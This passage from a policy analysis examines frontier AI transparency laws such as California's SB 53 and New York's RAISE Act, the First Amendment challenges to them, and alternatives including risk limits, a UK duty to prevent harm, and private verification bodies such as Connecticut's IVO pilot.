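SB 53 contains versions of most of what Anthropic proposed, but it does not require the responsible officer or certificate of compliance that Anthropic asked for, and it has no 30-day grace period. Anthropic's proposal did not include incident reports or regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also defined catastrophic risk as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats plus models acting autonomously against their developers' or users' intentions, which would have excluded a hacker using a model to black out a city.

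Suspicion is reasonable when a company proposes its own regulation, especially when it already does most of what the rule would require. The proposal would have added little to Anthropic's costs and more to those of a less open competitor. But it exempted start-ups and very small companies, so the added costs would have fallen on rivals that could afford them. In 2026, Anthropic went beyond disclosure and proposed a framework with stronger requirements.

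### Can outsiders compare the reports?

The Legislature wanted reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". SB 53 achieves the first of these much better than the other two.

A common list of topics makes omissions easier to spot. For instance, every large developer must describe how it protects model weights, so a reader can compare the frameworks and see which descriptions are short and vague. Without the list, a company could leave the subject out, and readers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten, had nothing in place, or preferred not to say.

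It is much harder to compare how dangerous the models are. Suppose one developer reports that its model refused 95% of a thousand requests for help with hacking, and another reports that ten specialists using its model for two weeks failed to break into a simulated power company. Both would have summarised an assessment and its results, as the law requires, but a reader could not tell which model was safer.

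The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Bommasani and colleagues had wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, so the Legislature adopted the disclosure they recommended without an important part of what would make it useful. The same problem has appeared at the federal level. Kolt and colleagues point out that President Joe Biden, in his executive order on AI, asked developers for "information, reports, or records" without specifying what those had to contain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, which did not state the prerequisites for its "comparable transparency reports".

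Supporters can reply that common measures could come later, and that regulators will choose better ones after seeing what companies already use. New York's new office has the power to write some of these measures. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes a single standard for internal-use risks across California, New York and the EU. Until somebody adopts such a standard, though, requiring companies to report on the same items will make their reports comparable mainly in their headings.

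### False statements and feeble plans

SB 53 also bans large developers from making misleading statements about following their own frameworks. Consumer protection law already covers some deceptive claims, but a company with no duty to report can avoid those rules by saying nothing.

The tobacco industry is an example of what can happen without prescribed reports. The companies' 1998 settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Lawsuits also made their internal research public, but only after the public had gone decades without it. Supporters of reporting want a company's account on record much earlier, while it can still affect decisions.

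But someone has to discover that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, seems right to object that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Under "trust but verify," companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check their claims. California enacted the companies' part of this bargain more fully than the public bodies' part. According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The remaining protections cover employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on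 another team who notices something wrong may not qualify.

The duty still has some force without routine checks, because a court could compare the unredacted documents a developer must keep with what its staff knew. Illinois will add audits in 2028, and the Carnegie paper says California needs to strengthen its own arrangements for evaluating models. Even then, a company that runs poor tests and sincerely reports a reassuring result does not break the ban, as long as its statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

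A company can also comply by truthfully describing a weak plan, such as one that sets the threshold for extra safeguards far too high. The Legislature came close to admitting this when it wrote that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Bommasani and colleagues argue that if outsiders can see and verify each company's safety measures, the laggards will attract scrutiny and companies will compete in a "race to the top". That could happen, but only if customers, investors or officials care enough to act on what they read. SB 53 also gives developers good reason to make vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks and each specific promise adds to that risk. New York's requirement to describe the ten topics "in detail" should limit this. The Carnegie writers list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes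 as it implements the law.

### Why reports might have to come first

A legislator who wanted in 2025 to limit how much a model could help someone attack a power company would have needed a test, a pass mark and a reason to believe that passing meant the company was safer. Bommasani and colleagues describe evaluation methods at that time as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can already do. Reports could show officials which tests companies use, what results they get and where safeguards fail. Toner and Fist had suggested much the same order in 2023, with reports coming before required results.

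Bommasani and colleagues also give three examples of regulation that worked: pesticide controls, building codes and seat belts. All three are rules about the product or its use, and none depends mainly on disclosure. They worked partly because regulators knew what to require. California's building code limits the height of a step to 7.5 inches. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, nine years before the federal government required belts in new cars, and the government estimates that belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year. Frontier AI does not yet have a comparably proven safety measure. The examples support requiring disclosure to help find one, but they give little support for requiring only disclosure.

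Among outcome-based rules, the argument is also stronger against numerical limits, which need a good measure from the start, than against broad duties, which may need one only later, if at all. Legislators evidently did not need years of reports before they could write the prohibition in New York's original RAISE Act, though someone might still object that it was uncertain or hard to enforce.

The more worrying possibility is that no stronger regulation follows the first stage of required reports. Tobacco is a bad precedent. The industry's first federal regulation, in 1966, was also a disclosure rule, which required one line on each pack warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The weaker federal rule then overrode the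 states' efforts. A federal AI law that required modest reports and cancelled stricter state laws could closely repeat this pattern.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for analysing the reports and basing decisions on them, so that disclosure does not become an end in itself, which some scholars call "transparency washing". SB 53 includes only parts of such a plan. From 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers, and the emergency office must summarise the incidents it has reviewed. Neither duty requires anyone to say whether the evidence now justifies a safety standard.

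### Who should read the reports

Publishing detailed reports in full could help competitors copy a model or criminals misuse it. Requiring publication could also raise a free speech problem in the United States, where courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A release date easily passes that test, but a company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe might not.

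Bommasani and colleagues think companies can publish a good deal without helping competitors or attackers. Competitors already know some of what companies keep from the public, and general descriptions of a risk rarely help an attacker. The researchers favour public reports where possible, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

Kolt and colleagues start from the opposite end and design a confidential system with different tiers of access. Noam Kolt led the paper at the University of Toronto, with co-authors from Google DeepMind, several universities and IAPS, among others. This is how their categories would apply to a model that can attack computer networks:

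| Type of information | Examples | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data, hardware, data centre locations, upcoming training runs | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws | Yes | Yes, sometimes with the developer's name removed |
| Mitigations | Encryption, access controls, staff and customer screening, cases where procedures failed | Yes | Yes |

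A developer would receive other developers' safety information only if it contributed its own. If one developer discovered that its model could get from a power company's office network into the company's industrial controllers, its rivals would learn about the danger and the safeguards that had failed, and could check their own models. They would not learn how the developer had trained the model. SB 53 has no such channel between competitors, and its incident reports leave out most near misses.

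The categories in the table can overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model behave as intended both improves safety and has commercial value, so it could belong in either tier. Removing a company's name may do little to hide its identity when only a handful of companies could have run the test. Kolt and colleagues also leave open when a developer should report, including whether a date or a dangerous test result should trigger the report.

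Others have since proposed confidential channels to fill particular gaps. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that each developer confidentially tell the federal government how far it has automated its own research, so that safety standards do not fall behind.

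Confidential reports depend heavily on whoever receives them. Any outside researcher can point out an obvious error in a published system card, but an error in a secret filing will go uncorrected unless an official notices it. Kolt and colleagues would therefore send reports only to agencies that can keep them secure, understand them, act on them and remain independent of the companies. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow, which will take time and skilled staff.

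## The case against prescribed reports

Critics of the reporting laws doubt that filing documents makes anyone safer, but they disagree about the remedy. Some think the duties are too rigid or too expensive, and would cut them back or replace them with a single federal law. Others think the duties are too weak, because a company can report a danger and carry on.

AI companies disagree among themselves. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. But in September 2026 Meta signed the White House's Joint Commitment, which carries no penalties. Elon Musk's xAI has sued over two other state AI laws. The US and California Chambers of Commerce have also fought compulsory reports on climate change in court.

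### Lists that go out of date

A fixed list of duties reflects what legislators knew when they wrote it. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 overall but objects to its fixed computing threshold. It says the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, after about four and a half years, developers could match a model at California's threshold with a tenth of the computation. The law would then miss dangerous models trained with less computation than the threshold, while still covering older, less efficient ones.

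The leading companies would probably stay above the threshold because they keep spending more on computation. The gap in coverage would matter most for rivals that reach the same abilities a few years later. The law's list of reportable incidents has a similar gap, since it leaves out most break-ins by AI agents that cause no death, injury or enormous damage.

Supporters can reply that California and New York can both update their rules, though California's Legislature must approve any change there. The broad topics in a safety framework should also outlast the numbers. For example, a duty to describe how a company protects its model weights will still make sense in 2030, even if the methods of protection change.

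### Routine and cost

Reason Foundation also worries that the quarterly summaries of internal risk will become a formality that "buries insights into true risks". The people best able to write a credible summary are often those who run the tests, so the time they spend on filings may come out of safety work. A company might also start to choose assessments that are easy to summarise.

The foundation somewhat overstates what SB 53 requires. It says large developers must file every quarter even when nothing has changed, but the law lets a company specify another reasonable schedule and covers only assessments the company has already made. Summarising a finished assessment shouldn't take long. The complaint is stronger against duties that create work but provide no new information, such as renewing a statement of addresses and shareholders every year.

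The complaint about overlapping laws comes mainly from opponents of state regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal statute to override state laws. FREOPP, another free-market think tank, argues in *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State* that complicated regulation protects incumbents because start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford the lawyers for fifty sets of rules.

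That applies poorly to these laws, which put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, though it may be true of AI laws in general. The states' laws have also become more similar. Reason Foundation gave New York's separate cost thresholds as an example of the patchwork, but New York has since adopted California's definitions. State laws could still diverge. A Michigan bill would cover any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of how much computation it used.

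No one seems to have published a measurement of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the 13 documents in the hypothetical reporting year described earlier cost $500,000 in staff time and legal fees. The total would be $6.5 million, which is 1.3% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.065% for one with $10 billion. Unless the true cost is many times higher, the largest developers can easily pay it, and the loss of specialists' time is a stronger objection than the expense. The argument about overlap is also a reason to make the rules uniform but not to make them lenient, since a company might well find one strict federal law cheaper to follow than several mild state laws.

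### Secrets and redactions

A detailed report can help attackers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, supports requiring companies to report serious incidents but questions how much the public should see when the details carry that risk. For example, an account of how an agent escaped its test environment might show someone how to get another agent out.

Prescribed reports could also help a developer's competitors. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. In its lawsuit against the law, xAI says these disclosures give competitors "a roadmap" to how it develops its models, according to National Law Review. xAI also argues that buyers care more about how well a product works than about its training data.

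SB 53 addresses both worries by allowing redactions, which leads to the opposite complaint, that the reports reveal too little. A company can remove anything that would reveal a security weakness, which is often what readers most need to know about. California's confidential filings are too short to fill the gap, so the full evidence may never reach an official. European officials and, from 2028, Illinois's auditors will see much more. The complaint is therefore a serious objection to California's law, but it doesn't show that every reporting law must either expose secrets or produce uninformative reports.

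### Reporting a danger and carrying on

The main objection from critics who find the laws too weak is that a developer can truthfully report that its model is dangerous and still release it, as long as its own framework allows the release.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions and became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. These critics see reporting as what remained after legislators removed the parts that could have stopped a company from launching a product.

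Publication could even do harm by giving false assurance. A customer who learns that a model has a safety framework and a risk report, both required by law, may wrongly assume that an official has approved them. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, agrees that "relying on labs to grade their own work isn't sufficient". He points out that banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and many shaky securities got top grades. He was warning against private testing firms with the same incentive, but a developer that writes its own risk assessment has a greater interest in the result.

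Defenders reasonably reply to the charge of false assurance that companies advertised their models as safe long before any law required reports, and that a prescribed report at least gives sceptics specific claims to check. The ban on misleading statements also makes some empty reassurance legally risky. Defenders have a weaker answer to the complaint that a company can carry on after reporting, and many accept the complaint. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, calls transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

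The remaining disagreement is about the political effect of reports. A weak law is a useful start if the reports build support for binding limits, but it may be worse than delaying legislation if they let legislators say the problem has been dealt with. Reason Foundation predicts that routine, uninformative filings could push legislators towards "heavier tools". These critics would welcome that, though the foundation would regret it.

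### When every company files the same report

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer makes a more theoretical argument in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article for the Wall Street Journal. He says that a regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and that the company knows this and acts strategically. If the law demands the same report from every company, safe and risky companies both file it, and the regulator cannot use it to tell them apart.

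Prescribed reports help only if reckless developers find it harder than others to file a reassuring one. Suppose two of ten developers are reckless, and all ten file reports that cover the required topics in reassuring language. An official who picks a developer at random has a 20% chance of picking a reckless one, and reading the reports doesn't change that. If one of the two reckless developers could not produce a reassuring report, only one of the nine reassuring reports would come from a reckless developer, and an official picking among those nine would have an 11% chance of choosing it.

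Penalties for false statements are supposed to create that difference, but California's are small. If a company had a 10% chance of being caught in a lie and would then pay the maximum penalty of $1 million, its expected penalty would be $100,000, which is trivial compared with the value of launching a frontier model on time. Even a 50% chance of being caught would raise the expected penalty to only $500,000, although the damage to the company's reputation might be much greater.

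The argument is right about reports that any company can fill in, but less convincing about reports whose contents depend on the facts. Fryer mentions New York's 72-hour rule for reporting incidents, which is an odd example of a uniform filing because a company with no incidents files nothing. Companies' test results also differ, sometimes greatly. But these differences can mislead, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one and may look more dangerous as a result.

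Reports can also be useful without ranking companies. If every developer disclosed that its newest model could attack industrial controllers, officials would learn that power companies needed better defences, even if they still did not know which developer was the most careless. Fryer's argument is therefore a stronger objection to using reports to compare developers than to using them to inform governments about the technology.

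Fryer's example of regulation backfiring is that some companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that chose candidates on merit better than people did, because the legal exposure was not worth it. Just before this, he discusses an Illinois law against using AI in hiring decisions with discriminatory outcomes. That law is closer to an outcome-based rule than to a reporting duty, so the example, if anything, counts against some of the alternatives to reports. Fryer favours liability and insurance, which also work by exposing companies to legal costs.

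### The constitutional objection

Even a useful report may be unconstitutional in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and it protects companies as well. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for compulsory disclosures:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what a speaker must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
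- Intermediate scrutiny, from a case called *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without being more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows disclosures in commercial speech that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

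Much depends on which test a judge applies, and that has become harder to predict. Courts have upheld warnings about mobile phone radiation under *Zauderer* but struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so courts may well consider a duty to describe that risk controversial.

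The ruling most often discussed in this context is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerns California's social media law, AB 587. The law made large platforms report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other listed categories, with statistics on what they had removed. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand because a platform only had to describe policies it already had. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. Smith (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that the category reports compelled non-commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny.

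The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* reproduces the core of the court's reasoning. The court said that a platform's terms may be commercial speech but its opinions about them are not, and that the law made companies describe their practices in the state's vocabulary. When California called the law a mere transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They also rejected the idea that information becomes commercial just because customters might want it, since a state could then force a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. The court did not decide whether a state may require a plain description of a company's terms and how it enforces them.

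A month earlier, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the same court had ruled on reports that online businesses had to give California about risks to children. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) explains that the judges could reject the whole requirement without looking at each company, because every covered business had to give an opinion on the same question. SB 53 also makes every large developer address the same risks, so a common format that makes reports easier to compare could make the law easier to challenge in court.

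### Facts pass more easily than predictions

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit blocked California from enforcing two climate disclosure laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2023 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. A coalition that included the US Chamber of Commerce and a national farmers' organisation had sued over the laws.

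Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court allowed required reports on a company's own emissions, and on those from the energy it buys, to continue. The court treated these reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about the company's operations that matter to investors. It decided that reports on emissions by suppliers and customers probably fail strict scrutiny, because the company does not control those sources and would often have to rely on estimates. It found that the climate-risk reports probably fail too, because they require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and judgments about how a company should respond to a politically contested problem.

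In reaching its decision, the court also credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report them, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). California had no comparable evidence for the parts of the laws that the court blocked. Defenders of SB 53 might therefore need to show a judge that AI reports change what companies do. The ruling is preliminary and the panel was divided, so a later decision may change it.

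The main test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013. The company sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He concluded that the training data summaries it requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its First Amendment claim. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer reports that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the transparency duties in SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, though Rashkovich expects California to win. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the law in a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The institute argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and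 that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

In that case, xAI also accuses California of forcing it to disclose trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). SB 53 is less open to that claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, objecting both to compelled speech and to restrictions on how it designs its models (Insurance Journal, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law*, 2026).

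Nobody seems to have sued over SB 53 itself by early December 2026. No court has applied the climate or social media rulings to frontier AI reports either, so this ranking is an inference from them:

| Duty | What the developer must say | Likely exposure | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic release details | Facts about a product, such as its date and languages | Low | A company's own emissions |
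| Incident reports | Mostly facts about a past event | Low | A company's own emissions |
| Test results and use of outside evaluators | Facts about the developer's own work | Low to medium | Training data summaries |
| Safety framework | Its policies, under topics the state chose | Medium | Social media terms and policies |
| Risk assessment at release | Predictions about a disputed danger | High | Climate-risk reports |
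| Internal-use summaries | Predictions about models that may not be on sale | High | Reports on risks to children |

A duty with high exposure could still survive in court. SB 53 requires developers to summarise assessments they have already made, using thresholds they chose themselves. Preventing mass deaths is a more urgent interest than informing investors, and AI risk divides the political parties less neatly than climate change does. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also do not bind the federal courts that cover New York and Illinois.

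Keeping a report confidential solves only some of these problems. It protects secrets and avoids the harm CalChamber (2025) raised when it said the climate-risk law would force companies into speech that "can't be undone". But Business2Community reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument based on the confidentiality of the children's risk reports. Confidentiality may even weaken a state's case, because customers and investors can't use a report they can't read to compare products. California would have to defend its internal-use summaries on public safety grounds instead.

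Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and to tie the disclosures to a product. For AI, this could mean publishing test results without an opinion on how likely a catastrophe is. Such a law would be more likely to survive a court challenge, but the reports would be less informative, since few readers can judge danger from test results. The EU requires developers to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and an American court would probably examine that part of a report most sceptically.

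In the climate case, the judges also noted that California could reduce emissions by regulating them directly. By the same reasoning, if a state wanted to prevent AI catastrophes, limits on what developers could release might be easier to defend in court than a requirement that they describe the risk.

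## Rules that set a safety result and leave the method open

Under the reporting laws, developers largely decide how safe a model needs to be. An outcome-based rule would take that decision away from them. Proposals for frontier AI include a limit on the risk a model may pose, a legal duty to prevent harm, and public safety goals, with licensed private bodies checking whether developers meet them. Of these, private checking has advanced furthest in American legislatures, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot.

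### A limit on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries have long set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth, but it can usually choose which precautions to take.

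A similar rule for frontier AI might forbid a developer to release a model that added more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Because this limit would apply to each model separately, the total risk could grow with the number of models. If five developers each kept one model exactly at the limit, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 0.5% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰). With five models each, it would be about 2.5%. Legislators would therefore have to decide whether the limit covered a model, a company or the whole industry, and an industry-wide limit would have to be divided among competitors.

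Choosing the acceptable level of risk is a political decision. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety, lists ten gaps in British policy, with the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds at the top. The committee argues that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That seems right. A developer's engineers may know better than any minister how likely an accident is, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths are worth risking.

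Nobody can yet calculate such a probability for a model with much confidence, so a workable rule would need to use something else in its place. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the agencies would also set the safeguards for each level. The more detailed those safeguards became, the less choice of method a developer would have, and the rule would turn into the technology-based kind that Coglianese and Lazer recommend only for stable technologies.

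### A duty to prevent harm

The Commons committee, which published its report on 18 November 2026, proposes a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This duty would be a principles-based rule and would not need a numerical target.

Britain has had a comparable duty for workplaces since 1974. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer can break the law by exposing people to a risk even if nobody gets hurt, and in court the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If Parliament copied those features for AI, a prosecutor could bring a case against a developer for releasing a model that could help someone black out a city, even if no blackout had happened. The developer would have to show that stronger safeguards were not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult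 if a rival was already using them.

Without a qualifier such as "reasonably practicable", a developer would be in breach whenever serious harm occurred, and no company could promise that a general-purpose model would never contribute to serious harm. The qualifier would allow a developer to argue that a safeguard was too expensive or made the model much less useful, and a court would have to decide whether that was true.

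The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that "no single approach is sufficient" and that Britain may need more than the duty, including targeted laws for known risks, a framework of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation that includes a convention on AI safety.

The committee also counts the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identifies, and recommends ways to close all of them. It does so because Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The other gaps include a legal power to examine models, independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, protection for whistleblowers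 and a power to stop deployment. An official could hardly enforce a duty to prevent harm without most of these. The committee would therefore add a required result to prescribed reports rather than replace them.

A British duty would also have trouble reaching the companies that develop most of the advanced models because, as the committee acknowledges, they are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make the duty a condition of selling in Britain, but that would do little about open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the copies can't be recalled.

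In September 2026 another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, considered who should be responsible. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) objects that large developers are far too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, and wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That is clearly the developer before release, but it is much less clear who it is once someone has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

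The idea has some political support. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that its report already contained many of the AI safety principles the Prime Minister set out on 30 November. Byrne has an interest in making that claim, and turning the principles into a statute would take much more work.

### Regulatory markets

Both a risk limit and a duty to prevent harm require a regulator that understands the technology, and governments struggle to hire the people. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* proposes to have private firms do much of the work. Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out a system that works like this:

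1. The government decides the outcomes, as measurable thresholds or as broader principles. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for licences. Each must show that its methods achieve the government's outcomes.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one, and it can switch.
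4. The private regulator writes the technical requirements and enforces them. It might analyse the company's data, build its own monitoring software or impose fines.
5. The government audits the results. It can take random samples or stage attacks, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Suppose the government required that no released model enable an amateur to break into a well-defended power company. One private regulator might make developers check the identity of customers who want hacking tools. Another might install software that watches for attacks in progress. The government would accept whichever method a developer bought, as long as the models did not enable amateurs to break in.

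In theory, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because they must all achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences. This depends on the government's audits. If officials cannot tell whether the safeguards are stopping amateurs or no amateur has tried yet, a private regulator can win customers by being less strict.

Clark and Hadfield want a market mainly because it would attract money and talent to regulation. They point out that in 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the budget of America's National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. If companies had to pay for regulation, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of doing it. Safety researchers could leave the AI companies to start regulatory firms, and Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's safety team doing so. They also think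 a developer might share data more willingly with a private firm, under a contract, than with a government that could misuse it.

The other advantage claimed for private regulators, that they leave a government with fewer organisations to oversee, doesn't apply to frontier AI, where about five large developers fall under the American laws. In an industry of a thousand companies, a government could oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead. Five regulators for five developers would leave it with as many organisations to watch as before, and one more layer between officials and the models.

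The small number of developers also threatens competition among regulators. Clark and Hadfield warn that a market with only two or three companies could hardly support several regulators. With five developers and three regulators, at least one regulator would have no more than one customer, and losing that customer could put it out of business. It might find other work in the AI industry, but it would still be in a weak position to rule against its biggest client.

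Clark and Hadfield also raise a political problem. After a serious accident, legislators may start dictating technical details, and companies that expect this will be less willing to cooperate with a private regulator whose authority might not last. Clark and Hadfield cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. They find private certification of medical devices and the approved bodies that regulate British lawyers more encouraging.

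### From a compulsory market to a voluntary certificate

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version of this design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would still license and oversee private bodies, but developers would choose whether to buy regulation from them rather than being legally required to. Developers that join and earn a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

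Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of system, calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). It argues that legislators should set one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. Fathom says competing IVOs could then improve their methods as the science changed, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work "does not hold up in the field".

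In 2025 California considered a version of this approach, SB 813, which Fathom backed. The bill would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. As introduced, it gave developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. It never reached the governor, and California adopted SB 53's reporting duties instead.

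### Connecticut's pilot

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five IVOs. These organizations can verify any kind of AI model, and the harms covered include injury, property damage and breaches of data privacy, so both frontier developers and companies with customer service chatbots could apply.

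Fathom describes the IVOs as checking products against safety standards set by the state. The act gives the verifiers a larger role than that. Each applicant must name the risks it will cover and then propose:

- a definition of the acceptable level of each risk
- measurable metrics, with a target for each and the data behind the target
- a method for checking that verified models keep meeting the targets

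The department then signs an agreement with each IVO that sets the scope of the IVO's programme and the minimum standards for its audits. The department can refuse a bad proposal, but the IVO is the first to propose what level of risk is acceptable. Two IVOs covering the same risk could propose different levels, and the act doesn't require the department to make them match. In Clark and Hadfield's design, by contrast, the government sets the outcomes so that private regulators cannot compete on them.

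The pilot is fairly careful in other ways. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, use or setting, and must send data and an annual report to the department. The department can drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, provided the harm reflects a material flaw in the IVO's methods. The department can also act before any harm occurs if the verification is ineffective or misleading.

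The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when it will be eighteen months old. That should be long enough to learn whether companies want to join and whether the metrics are usable, but it is far too short to learn whether verification prevents rare disasters, because the verified models will probably cause none in that time even if verification doesn't work.

Sources differ on which state went first. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* names Connecticut, while Fathom calls Connecticut the second state to "advance" the model. The other candidate is Virginia, but published accounts disagree on whether its act sets up IVOs or only orders a study of them. If it only orders a study, both descriptions of Connecticut could be correct.

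### The FRONTIER Act

The federal version has changed several times. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire at least one IVO licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). According to a summary of the bill quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the IVO would check that the developer was following its own safety framework and judge whether the framework was adequate.

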